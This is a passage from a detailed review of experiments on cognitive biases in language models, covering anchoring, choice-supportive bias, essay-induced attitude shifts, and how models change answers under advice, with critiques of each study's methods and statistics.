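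The measures may overstate anchoring in the weaker models. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so a shift away from the anchors also counts as anchoring. The relative error ignores direction too, and ordinary randomness in the answers raises it. A model might answer 8 kg half the time and 12 kg the other half, whatever the opening sentence. Pairs of its answers would agree half the time, differ by 50% a quarter of the time and differ by 33% the rest. The average error would be 0.21, which is over the threshold even though the anchor had no effect. The significance test should exclude most such questions from the anchored share, but it doesn't separate a pull toward 114 from a change that any odd opening sentence would cause.

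*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* uses 100 questions from earlier anchoring studies, each with nine possible answers, and adds a sentence about a slot machine that contains a low or high number. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same length replaces the number. The experiment measures the probability the model gives each option, rather than sampling answers, and averages the options, weighted by those probabilities. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) also argues for looking at probabilities, because repeating a human experiment on a model doesn't measure how much each part of the prompt contributes to its answer.

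All four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from 2024, shifted their answers toward the anchor number. The instruction-tuned Qwen model shifted most, by 14% of the range of options toward low anchors and 20% toward high ones. On a question with options from 15 to 49 days, it would shift about five days down or seven days up. The instruction-tuned Llama model shifted only 6% toward low anchors and 2% toward high ones. The control contains the same sentence without a number, so the number itself must have caused the shifts.

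Even so, the result depends on the number of answer options. With nine options, the tuned Qwen model moved in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of the questions. With two options, it did so on only 2%, and on average it moved away from the anchors. The anchor is also always among the options, so some of the effect may be a tendency to pick a number that has just appeared.

The clearest test of whether anchoring is reasonable inference changes only the stated source of the anchor. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran this test on current models in October and November 2026. Jhang used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 newly written, with anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. In one condition, the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator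 and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. In the other, it attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. A model that reasons well should ignore the random number but may follow the reference source.

Jhang calculated the index on logarithms, so that a given percentage change counts equally for large and small quantities:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

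If the true value is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600, and the denominator is ln(1,350/600), or 0.81. Estimates of 990 and 900 would give an index of ln(990/900)/0.81, or 0.12. The model's selectivity is its index for reliable anchors minus its index for random ones, which would be zero if both kinds influenced it equally.

With random anchors, the index was 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Jhang ran without its reasoning mode. The model's estimates moved almost as far as the random numbers did. For gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, the index was 0.04. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. The preregistered tests found no significant effect of random anchors in Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, which doesn't prove there was none. Jhang didn't run these tests on GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash because they already answered too many of the questions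 correctly in a trial run.

Qwen3-8B's result looks like a model continuing from a number it has just read. Reasonable inference can't explain it, since the prompt said that the number was random. It also doesn't look much like imitation of people, who respond weakly or not at all to random anchors. The other models show that a transformer can learn to ignore such a number almost completely.

The selectivity figures are harder to interpret. Jhang found no uniform pattern across models in how they treated the two sources, and notes that a model that can already answer correctly is right to ignore even a reliable source when that source is wrong. A separate experiment in the same study gives a clearer contrast. Models judged which of two everyday options was better for somebody, after the prompt had labeled one as the current arrangement or the default. When the prompt said that this label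 was random, no test confirmed that it had an effect. Advice from an independent adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances shifted the judgments of all six model configurations by more than five percentage points.

The study also tested hindsight bias, people's tendency to overrate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings showed the opposite pattern. After being told an outcome and asked to disregard it, they rated it less likely than they had before. Imitating biased people would not produce this result, though the instruction to disregard the outcome may have made the models overcorrect.

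### Remedies in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the anchor. Lou and Sun tried this on the 12 questions with predictions. They also tried prompting the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), to state general principles first, and to reflect on its answer and correct it. None of the four prompts worked: GPT-4's average shift had been 0.88 of the distance between the anchors, and it stayed between 0.87 and 0.92. On one question with predictions 8 units apart, both GPT-4 and GPT-4o shifted by the full 8 units despite the instruction to ignore the prediction.

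Chain-of-thought may have failed because there was so little to reason from. Reasoning step by step about the Ottawa question doesn't produce a weather forecast, so the prediction remains the best information in the prompt.

Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better. On eight of the 12 questions, the predictions lay on either side of the answer it gave without them, and showing both brought it back almost exactly to that answer. On the other four they did not, and its answer stayed well away from the original. In one case, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without predictions and about 453,500 with both. Choosing a value somewhere between the two predictions would produce this pattern, so the remedy depends on the anchors happening to cancel out.

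The unanchored answer is also a questionable standard. On the question with predictions 16 degrees apart, as in the Ottawa example, GPT-4 answered 68 in all 30 runs that included no prediction. That was last Sunday's temperature, so the supposedly unbiased answer was a copy of the reference figure.

Huang and colleagues tested other remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had shown anchoring on 35% and 40% of the questions, respectively. Asking the models to think carefully raised these shares slightly, to 37% and 43%. Letting them revise their answers raised the shares to 38% and 48%. Further training on unbiased conversations lowered them by only one to three percentage points. The best remedy was to have the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering. This cut Llama's share to 25%, but Qwen's was still 41%, because its anchoring fell on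 the semantic questions but rose from 35% to 50% on the numerical ones.

In the negotiations, warning Llama 3 buyers about the seller's tactic raised their average utility from −0.21 to −0.02, still below the 0.42 they averaged when the seller had no instruction to open high. The warning made little difference for GPT-4o.

Jhang mainly tested whether a model does better if it gives several estimates. The average of two guesses from the same person is often more accurate than a single guess, especially if time passes between them. Jhang asked models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and took the weighted average. With random anchors, this reduced Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Estimates in the same reply can influence one another, so they are not separate in the way a person's guesses can be.

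The same remedy had mixed effects on other judgments. In one test, the prompt revealed what had happened and asked again how likely it was, so the answer should have been close to 100%. Giving five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 percentage points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. The increase for gpt-oss-120b was the only one of 45 preregistered results in the main study that clearly exceeded the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance was worth caring about.

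A follow-up experiment used four smaller models to examine why the format can make estimates worse. On probability problems with a known answer, the average error was 5.1 percentage points for a direct answer, 7.8 when the prompt asked for several estimates, and 10.5 when it also asked for weights. Ignoring the weights and taking a plain average of the same estimates made almost no difference, so the extra error came from asking for the weights rather than using them. Simply asking the models to work through the arithmetic reduced the error to 0.8 points.

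Jhang also tried unusual answer scales, reasoning that a model asked for a number from 0 to 13 can't easily copy a percentage from the prompt. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, these scales reduced the effect of irrelevant anchors on GPT-4o-mini from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. In a larger test without anchors, they cut the share of answers that repeated a number from the prompt from 31% to 1%, but the average error rose by 6.8 points.

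### Do stronger models anchor less?

Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and the least in models trained to reason at length. Lou and Sun concluded that stronger models were more consistently biased. These findings can both be true, because a stronger model's estimates could shift toward the anchor more consistently but by a smaller amount.

Lou and Sun found that answers moved in the opposite direction to the anchors in only 11 of 162 comparisons, nine of them from GPT-3.5. But when GPT-3.5 did move toward the anchors, it often moved further than the stronger models. On one question with anchors 32 apart, its answers shifted by 17.2, GPT-4's by 6.1 and GPT-4o's by 1.7. The stronger models' answers also varied very little from one run to the next, so even small shifts were statistically significant. On a question with anchors 10 apart, GPT-4 shifted by 0.8, an index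 of 0.08, and the chance of a difference that large arising at random was less than one in a billion.

The kind of anchor matters too. A more capable model should be better at ignoring a number from a slot machine, but it has no reason to follow an expert's prediction less closely. If so, the findings of Lou and Sun and those of Huang and colleagues could both be right for the questions each studied.

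Confidence may also account for some of the difference. Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman (2026) found that it makes models less susceptible to anchors, whether or not their answers are right. A large model may therefore have a low index because it knows more facts, or is more sure of them, rather than because it handles irrelevant numbers better. Testing this would require questions on which the large and small models are equally unsure.

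A model's size alone is a poor guide to how susceptible it is to anchoring. In the SynAnchors results, GPT-4o-mini, which Huang and colleagues class as a large model, was anchored on more of the semantic questions than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they class as light.

The best evidence on whether reasoning reduces anchoring comes from comparing related models. Takenami and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model developed from it. A high opening price reduced the buyer's utility by 0.41 with Qwen2.5 and by 0.26 with QwQ. When the buyer was warned about this tactic, the reductions were 0.20 and zero. Without a warning, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did no better than GPT-4o, losing 0.40 against 0.38, but with one it lost 0.20 against 0.32. The paper's general conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring therefore holds for o1 only when the buyer is warned.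 Reasoning can also prolong an anchor's influence by repeating it. Huang and colleagues found that the anchor appeared more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions where the model was anchored.

### Could the models have memorised the questions?

Several experiments reuse well-known material. Wu and colleagues adapted 20 questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study, including one on the highest temperature recorded in Antarctica, with anchors of 15°F and 85°F. A model whose training data included such questions might repeat the published human result. It might also have learned the correct answer, which would make it look unaffected by the anchors.

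Memory of published experiments can't explain most of the anchoring in these studies. Huang and colleagues wrote new questions with the help of DeepSeek-R1, kept those unlikely to be familiar to common models, and still found anchoring in all 11 models. Qwen3-8B's anchoring index of 0.95 for random numbers is far above any textbook figure for people. Random anchors hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, although their training data almost certainly describes the wheel-of-fortune experiment many times. These two models may have recognised the set-up and corrected for it, which new wording alone would not prevent.

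Remembered answers are a more serious problem, and a growing one. Huang and colleagues published their questions in 2025, so later models could have trained on them. By October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall too many of the answers in Jhang's trial set, which mixed SynAnchors questions with new ones. A low anchoring index on factual questions is now weak evidence that such models resist anchoring. Questions about quantities that nobody can look up, such as next week's temperature or the right price for a used stool, avoid this problem. But on these questions, a shift toward the anchor usually counts as a bias only if the anchor is not a plausible hint.

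## Experiments on how models judge the options they chose

Choice-supportive bias would start with the model's own decision, whereas anchors usually come from outside the model. Zhuang and colleagues looked for this bias in models available in 2024 from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They ran a memory test, adapted from one by Henkel and Mather, and an evaluation test that needs no recall.

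### Recalling features

In the memory test, 17 models each chose one option from each of five pairs. Every option had ten features, some good (such as very comfortable seats) and some bad (an unidentified rattling sound). Later in the same conversation, each model had to match a mixed list of old and new features to the options, as students did in the human experiments. Zhuang and colleagues shuffled the options and features in every round. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

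When asked which option a good feature belonged to, most models tended to credit it to the one they had chosen. Accuracy depended far more on whether an option had been chosen than on which model was recalling it. Most models recognised new features as new, so they rarely made up advantages for their choices, unlike the people in Henkel and Mather's experiment.

The GPT models tended to assign bad features to the chosen option too. Models from the other families either resembled people, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, or favoured their choices more strongly than people do, as Llama 3.1 8B did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the models with no significant choice-supportive bias in this test.

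The GPT pattern is odd for a choice-supportive bias, since attributing a flaw such as a rattle to the chosen car doesn't make it look better. One possible cause is that the model repeats the chosen option's name when announcing its choice, which may make that name more likely to come up in later answers. The bias was also generally weaker in the larger models of a family. That would make sense if the bias affects only guesses and larger models guess less because they are better at finding features in their context. Imitating human writing wouldn't obviously produce either pattern.

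### Interpreting neutral traits

In the evaluation test, each model chose between two job candidates, who had each been randomly assigned three good, three bad and three neutral traits. The model then explained what the neutral traits meant for both candidates. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Nineteen models each took the test 50 times.

All 19 models interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively on average. For the chosen candidate, most average scores were positive or close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B showed the least bias. Zhuang and colleagues then tested four other subjects (life choices, personal preferences, public policy and healthcare) with GPT-4o as the evaluating model, and found a significant gap between chosen and rejected options in all four.

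Zhuang and colleagues also gave the hiring scenario to 284 adults, nearly all of whom had a degree or were studying for one. GPT-4o scored the adults' explanations in the same way. The scores averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one. The researchers concluded that many models were less biased than educated people.

*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test on four models with features taken from product reviews and film data.

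| Who chose | Chosen option | Rejected option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 284 people | 2.11 | −2.17 | 4.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 | −2.54 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o | 2.30 | −3.00 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 | −3.30 | 5.37 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.46 |

The comparison with people is rough because people and models chose between different options. Still, three of the four models had a gap at least as wide as the human one, while Qwen3 had almost none. If every model absorbed the bias from human text, it should not vary this much, unless post-training removed it from Qwen3.

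People and models may also reach similar scores in different ways. One participant defended a trait of the chosen candidate by saying that results matter more than process, and argued against a trait of the rejected one by saying that people can achieve great things without fussing over details. Zhuang and colleagues saw no such appeals to personal values in the models' answers.

The scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment. Three of the researchers checked more than 100 of its scores in a pilot and agreed that they were valid. But an explanation often reveals which candidate won, and this may lead GPT-4o to score the same sentence as praise for one candidate and criticism of the other. Removing any mention of the outcome before scoring would have guarded against this. In the extra scenarios, GPT-4o also scored its own explanations.

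### "Chosen by you"

When Zhuang and colleagues changed the prompt from saying that a candidate "was chosen" to "was chosen by you", the average score rose from 2.30 to 3.50 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one. This widened the gap from 3.9 to 5.8. The researchers attribute the effect to perceived control, since people also tend to defend a decision more when they feel that it was theirs.

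Zhuang and colleagues report a significant gap under each wording but don't test whether the wording changed the gap. The figures they label as standard errors run up to 2.09, but with 50 runs on a scale from −5 to 5, a standard error can be at most about 0.7. If the figures are actually standard deviations, the gap grew by 1.9 points with a standard error of about 0.35, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. But the result comes from one scenario and one model, which they don't name.

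It is also unclear whose choice the model was judging. In the description of the method, one model makes the decision and a second evaluates the candidates, but in the account of the results, a single model does both. If there was a second model, "by you" was false, and the original prompt gave that model no reason to treat the choice as its own. Its favourable view of the chosen candidate would be partly reasonable, because the first model had compared the two candidates and preferred that one. If a single model did both, "by you" only repeated what was already in its context.

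The phrase "the candidate chosen by you" may also change the task. A person would probably read it as a request to defend the choice, and a model trained to be helpful may respond the same way. Versions with "chosen by your colleague" or "chosen by a coin toss" would help separate the effect of ownership from the effect of this implied request.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model's tendency to stick to an earlier answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model it wrote something does not by itself make the model rate it higher.

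### Does choosing cause the preference?

A model may describe its chosen candidate positively because it favored that candidate before choosing. Psychologists have argued for years about the same problem in studies of people. In the free-choice method, which dates from 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down, which psychologists took to mean that choosing changes preferences.

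Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same shift can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 people give a red mug and a blue mug the same rating, although 50 prefer the red one by a point and 50 prefer the blue one by a point. Each person then picks the mug they prefer. If they rate the mugs more accurately the second time, everybody will put the chosen mug one point ahead. The experimenter will record a shift toward the chosen mug, but the choice only revealed which mug each person already preferred.

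They tested this by having people choose only after ranking the items twice. The item that people later chose still tended to rise between the two rankings, before they had made the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be saved. The flaw is still a problem in practice, since three experiments had found that it alone could produce a significant apparent change, according to the review *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*. Choosing does seem to have some real effect on people, as Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman concluded in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* from a meta-analysis of studies designed to avoid the flaw.

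The objection applies to the evaluation test because the model already had the neutral traits when it made its choice. Suppose a model randomly scores each candidate's neutral traits as either slightly good (+1) or slightly bad (−1), then chooses the candidate with the higher score. Half the time the scores differ, so the chosen candidate has 1 and the rejected one has −1. The rest of the time the scores are the same, and they average zero. Over many runs, chosen candidates average 0.5 and rejected ones −0.5, even though choosing a candidate didn't change its score.

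That gap of 1 is much smaller than the gaps of about 4 or 5 that several models showed. An existing preference could explain the larger gaps only if the supposedly neutral traits mattered a good deal to the model. For the four extra scenarios, the researchers screened the traits by hand to make sure they were neutral. Existing preferences therefore probably explain only part of these gaps, but we can't tell how much without a condition in which the model makes no choice.

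The best remedy is to separate the choice from the preference. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes a method called blind choice, in which people believe they are choosing but have no influence on the outcome. An experimenter could ask a model to choose between "candidate 1" and "candidate 2" before showing it any descriptions, or could insert a false record of the choice, as Henkel and Mather did.

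Models don't always accept false records of their choices, though. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, pick the better of two answers and give reasons. The next message calmly told them that they had preferred the other answer and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a similar test, 50 people failed to notice 91% of the switches.

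The models could find their real choice by rereading their first reply. When Wu limited that reply to a label, with no reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still almost never accepted the false choice. Models also accepted it more often when their first preference had been weak. An experimenter who wants a model to believe it made a different choice should therefore edit its earlier reply rather than just contradict it in the next message.

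### Essays about Putin

Experimenters can also avoid the free-choice problem by deciding what the model does and varying only whether the model appears to have a choice. Psychologists use this method to study cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who write an essay against their own view often move toward the essay's position afterwards, especially if they think they wrote it freely. Someone who was ordered to write the essay can explain writing it by pointing to the order.

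*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin changed GPT-4o's opinion of him. In 150 separate conversations, the model wrote an essay for or against Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. It then answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales, after being told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. Its opinion of Putin was about one standard deviation higher than in the control condition after a favourable essay, and about one lower after an unfavourable essay.

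A second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o could choose which essay to write. In half of them, the prompt ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, the prompt said that the model could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful because the researchers already had plenty of the other.

| Essay | Shift from control, ordered | Shift from control, "free" choice |
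|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

The shifts are in standard deviations. The illusion of choice made them significantly larger, but about three quarters of the effect occurred without it. By contrast, people usually change their attitudes little or not at all when they have no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that much of the shift may come simply from having a favourable or unfavourable text in the context, but argue that this can't explain the effect of choice, which they interpret as a functional analog of human selfhood.

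Lehr and colleagues considered whether the effect arose because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice. Claude 3.5 rated the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were, and controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect. But the prompts also differed in tone, since one gave an order and the other made a polite request and gave a reason. The researchers also note that the effects are far larger than any found in people. This comparison exaggerates the model's effects, because they were measured in standard deviations, and repeated answers from one model usually vary less than answers from different people.

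In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study three times, adding a condition in which the user's message supplied the essay. GPT-4o's opinions shifted toward the essay whether or not it had written it. This is good evidence that the basic effect doesn't depend on the model writing the essay. Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, so they have no direct evidence against the effect of choice. They argue that models often respond to small, arbitrary changes in a prompt, and that nothing distinguishes the change made in the second study from these. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues say that they only ever claimed mimicry, not sentience, and that their new data invalidate the criticism.

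A simpler explanation for the effect of choice requires neither discomfort nor a self. Someone who has just praised Putin will probably go on to rate him well, especially if they chose to praise him rather than being ordered to. A model that has learned this about writers would show both the basic effect and the extra effect of choice. Self-perception theory in psychology similarly holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model another person's essay, varying whether that person wrote it freely, and asking the model to predict the person's opinion. If the prediction shifts by about as much as the model's own opinion did, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to a self.

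On this explanation, the effect comes from human text, but it reflects something true about writers rather than an error in the text. The same could be true of choice-supportive bias. Zhuang and colleagues say this bias probably comes from training data, but they don't test that. The later study suggests that models learn to link being chosen with praise because the two often occur together in text. But they would do so even if every writer judged perfectly, since sensible people choose the better option and then say why it is better. A model could learn the link from such writing and apply it where it doesn't hold.

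### Removing the bias

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues tried to break this link with further training. Their method, Reasoning Dependency Generation, starts with generic options such as "Car A" and "Car B", so that a model can't fall back on opinions about real products. Software then gives the options good, bad and neutral features and a setting, such as a professional who is weighing the long-term effects for a company. From these ingredients it builds two kinds of training examples:

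- In the first kind, the software labels an option as chosen at random, and the model evaluates features of both the chosen and the rejected option. The same feature can appear on either side, and the training answers judge it on its own merits.
- In the second kind, the model chooses an option and then says which features belonged to which option, with some new features mixed in. The training answers follow the facts in the prompt.

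The team trained GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,000 examples of the first kind and then 500 of the second. They compared this training with four kinds of prompt that other researchers had developed mainly to reduce social biases. The table gives the average reduction in bias across the four models, and a negative number means the bias grew.

| Remedy | Memory test | Evaluation test |
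|---|---|---|
| Training on both kinds of example | 81.5% | 94.3% |
| Training on evaluation examples only | −20.5% | 88.2% |
| Training on recall examples only | 54.2% | 38.8% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | −104.7% | 88.2% |
| Self-debiasing prompt | −68.7% | 55.4% |
| Explicit debiasing prompt | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| Counterfactual prompt | −441.3% | 74.0% |

In the evaluation test, the prompts narrowed the gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt. The chain-of-thought prompt reduced DeepSeek-R1's gap from 5.37 points to 0.01. The self-debiasing prompt overcorrected the same model, which then favoured the rejected option by 2.22 points.

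In the memory test, the prompts made the bias worse in seven of the 16 combinations. The percentage changes make the harm look greater than it was, because two of the models had little bias to begin with. Qwen3's accuracy differed between chosen and rejected options by an average of only 3.6 percentage points. The counterfactual prompt raised the difference to 32 points, which counts as a change of −792%. Even so, the harm was real, since the same prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on features of the rejected options from over 80% to under 30%.

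The measure also counts errors that don't favour the chosen option, because it averages the sizes of the accuracy gaps for good and bad features, regardless of direction. A model that wrongly attributed every bad feature to its chosen option would still score as biased in favour of that option. Before training, GPT-4o-mini was 32 points more accurate on the good features of its chosen options than on those of rejected ones, and 10 points more accurate on the bad features. Part of its score therefore reflects a tendency to name the chosen option whether the feature is good or bad.

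The 81.5% figure has a more serious problem. Before training, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 assigned between 79% and 87% of the original features correctly. Afterwards, both were correct about 50% of the time, for chosen and rejected options alike. Random guessing between the two options would give the same result, and so would show no bias. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues write that the training preserved factual accuracy, and the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by only about one point. But unless the accuracy figures before and after training are on different scales, these two models lost most of their ability to recall which option had which feature.

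The 94.3% reduction in the evaluation test doesn't have this problem. The test options were new to the models, since their features came from product reviews and film data. However, the questions had much the same form as the training examples, and the sample training prompt includes an explicit instruction not to let the selection influence the evaluation. The models may have learned to be even-handed when a question labels one option as chosen and another as rejected. The test didn't measure whether they would be equally fair to a rejected option in an ordinary conversation, where nobody labels it.

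## Experiments on whether models change their answers

Choice-supportive bias can also appear as reluctance to give up an option. Measuring this reluctance requires a baseline, because a model asked the same question twice will sometimes give different answers by chance. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found a way to get that baseline in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a July 2025 preprint.

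### Hiding the first answer

The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. After the model answered, a second prompt gave it advice that supposedly came from another language model and said how often that adviser was right, from 50% to 100%. The researchers had made up the advice, which agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The model then gave a final answer.

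The model's first answer was visible in the conversation in half the trials, and the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the other half. Researchers can't do this with people, who remember what they just answered and how sure they said they were. Without its first answer in the context, a model has to answer the question as if for the first time.

Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence without asking for it. They used its logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each possible token. If x(a) and x(b) are the logits for the two options, then

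confidence in a = exp(x(a)/3.3) / [exp(x(a)/3.3) + exp(x(b)/3.3)].

Without the division by 3.3, the model's probabilities were too extreme. The researchers chose 3.3 because it made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on 40,000 other questions. The division turns a raw probability of 99% into a confidence of about 80%.

The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Under opposing advice, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. When the advice was blank, the model changed its answer about 12% of the time with the first answer hidden (inferred from the averages) and never with it visible.

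Some of this difference may be harmless, because a fresh answer to a hard question can differ by chance and there is nothing wrong with keeping the first one. But seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on average. That is harder to justify, because the answer was a single letter with no reasoning, so it added no information about latitudes that the model could not already work out from the question.

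Three other models showed the effect. The last column gives the difference between hidden and visible answers across all kinds of advice, in percentage points.

| Model | Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed under opposing advice, answer visible | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 19.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 15.3 |
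| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | 24.5 |

When GPT-4o received no advice, it changed 0.7% of its answers if it could see them and 35.2% if they were hidden. When it received opposing advice, it changed most of its answers in both cases. Keeping a visible answer is easier to justify for o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, because the answer may come from reasoning that is no longer in the context. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all, so the researchers could not analyse it further.

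### Does it matter whose answer it is?

The model might keep a visible answer for reasons unrelated to ownership, such as copying it without looking at the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, and in some trials replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was not simply copying whatever answer it saw. But it still kept about a quarter of the planted answers on a very easy task, so copying may play a larger part when the model is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

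Text in the context might also outweigh knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so that both the facts and the first answer were in the context. The model changed 17.2% of its first answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden, about the same difference as before. This rules out a general preference for context over stored knowledge as the main cause, but position could still have an effect, since the first answer presumably came after the list and was easier to find than one line among 400.

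In the last of these experiments, the prompt said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, which is not a significant difference. An anchor should influence the model whoever supplied it, so this is good evidence that the effect depends on ownership. The result is also the opposite of what we would expect if the model were making reasonable inferences, because it should then give another model's answer more weight than its own.

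However, the new prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer. Including the warning in both prompts would have made the comparison fairer.

### How much should advice count?

Because each piece of advice came with a stated accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could calculate how far it should have moved the model. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.80 in option B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The adviser would pick A 30% of the time if B were correct and 70% of the time if A were correct. By Bayes' rule,

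confidence in B = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63.

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the same adviser had picked B, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56/0.62, or 0.90.

When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma 3 12B's confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. In this example, its confidence would fall from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch to A. Supporting advice changed its confidence by 1.095 times the correct amount, which would take it from 0.80 to 0.91. The ratios for opposing and supporting advice were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

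When the correct change in confidence is tiny, even a small error produces a huge ratio, which can inflate the average. Confidence also has less room to rise from 0.80 than to fall, which limits any over-reaction to supporting advice. But even in this example, the largest possible rise would be almost twice the correct one, and the model's average was far below that. Using a simple difference instead of a ratio leads to the same conclusion. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence was 0.30 too low on average.

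A rational model should switch answers when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, so an adviser with 60% accuracy should overturn only answers with a confidence below 0.60. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time at any confidence up to about 0.92 with that adviser, and up to 0.96 with an adviser of 70% accuracy.

It followed even an adviser with 50% accuracy more than half the time when its own confidence was below 0.77. The prompt pointed out that such an adviser is no better than a coin toss on a question with two options. Similarly, Qwen3-8B's estimates followed numbers that its prompt described as random.

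### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same model can keep its answers too firmly and also change them too easily, because the two errors have different triggers. When its first answer is visible, the model's confidence in it rises, whatever the advice. Opposing advice lowers that confidence too much, whether or not the answer is visible. The next table shows how far each model's final confidence in its first answer was from the correct value, with positive numbers indicating overconfidence.

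| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Supporting | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Supporting | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Opposing | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Opposing | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

When Gemma 3 27B could see its answer and the advice opposed it, its confidence was almost exactly right on average, because two large errors cancelled out. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence too much, and the criticism lowered it too much. Testing only that condition would therefore give the false impression that the model weighs criticism well. In GPT-4o the errors don't cancel, because the over-reaction to criticism is much stronger than the boost from seeing its own answer.

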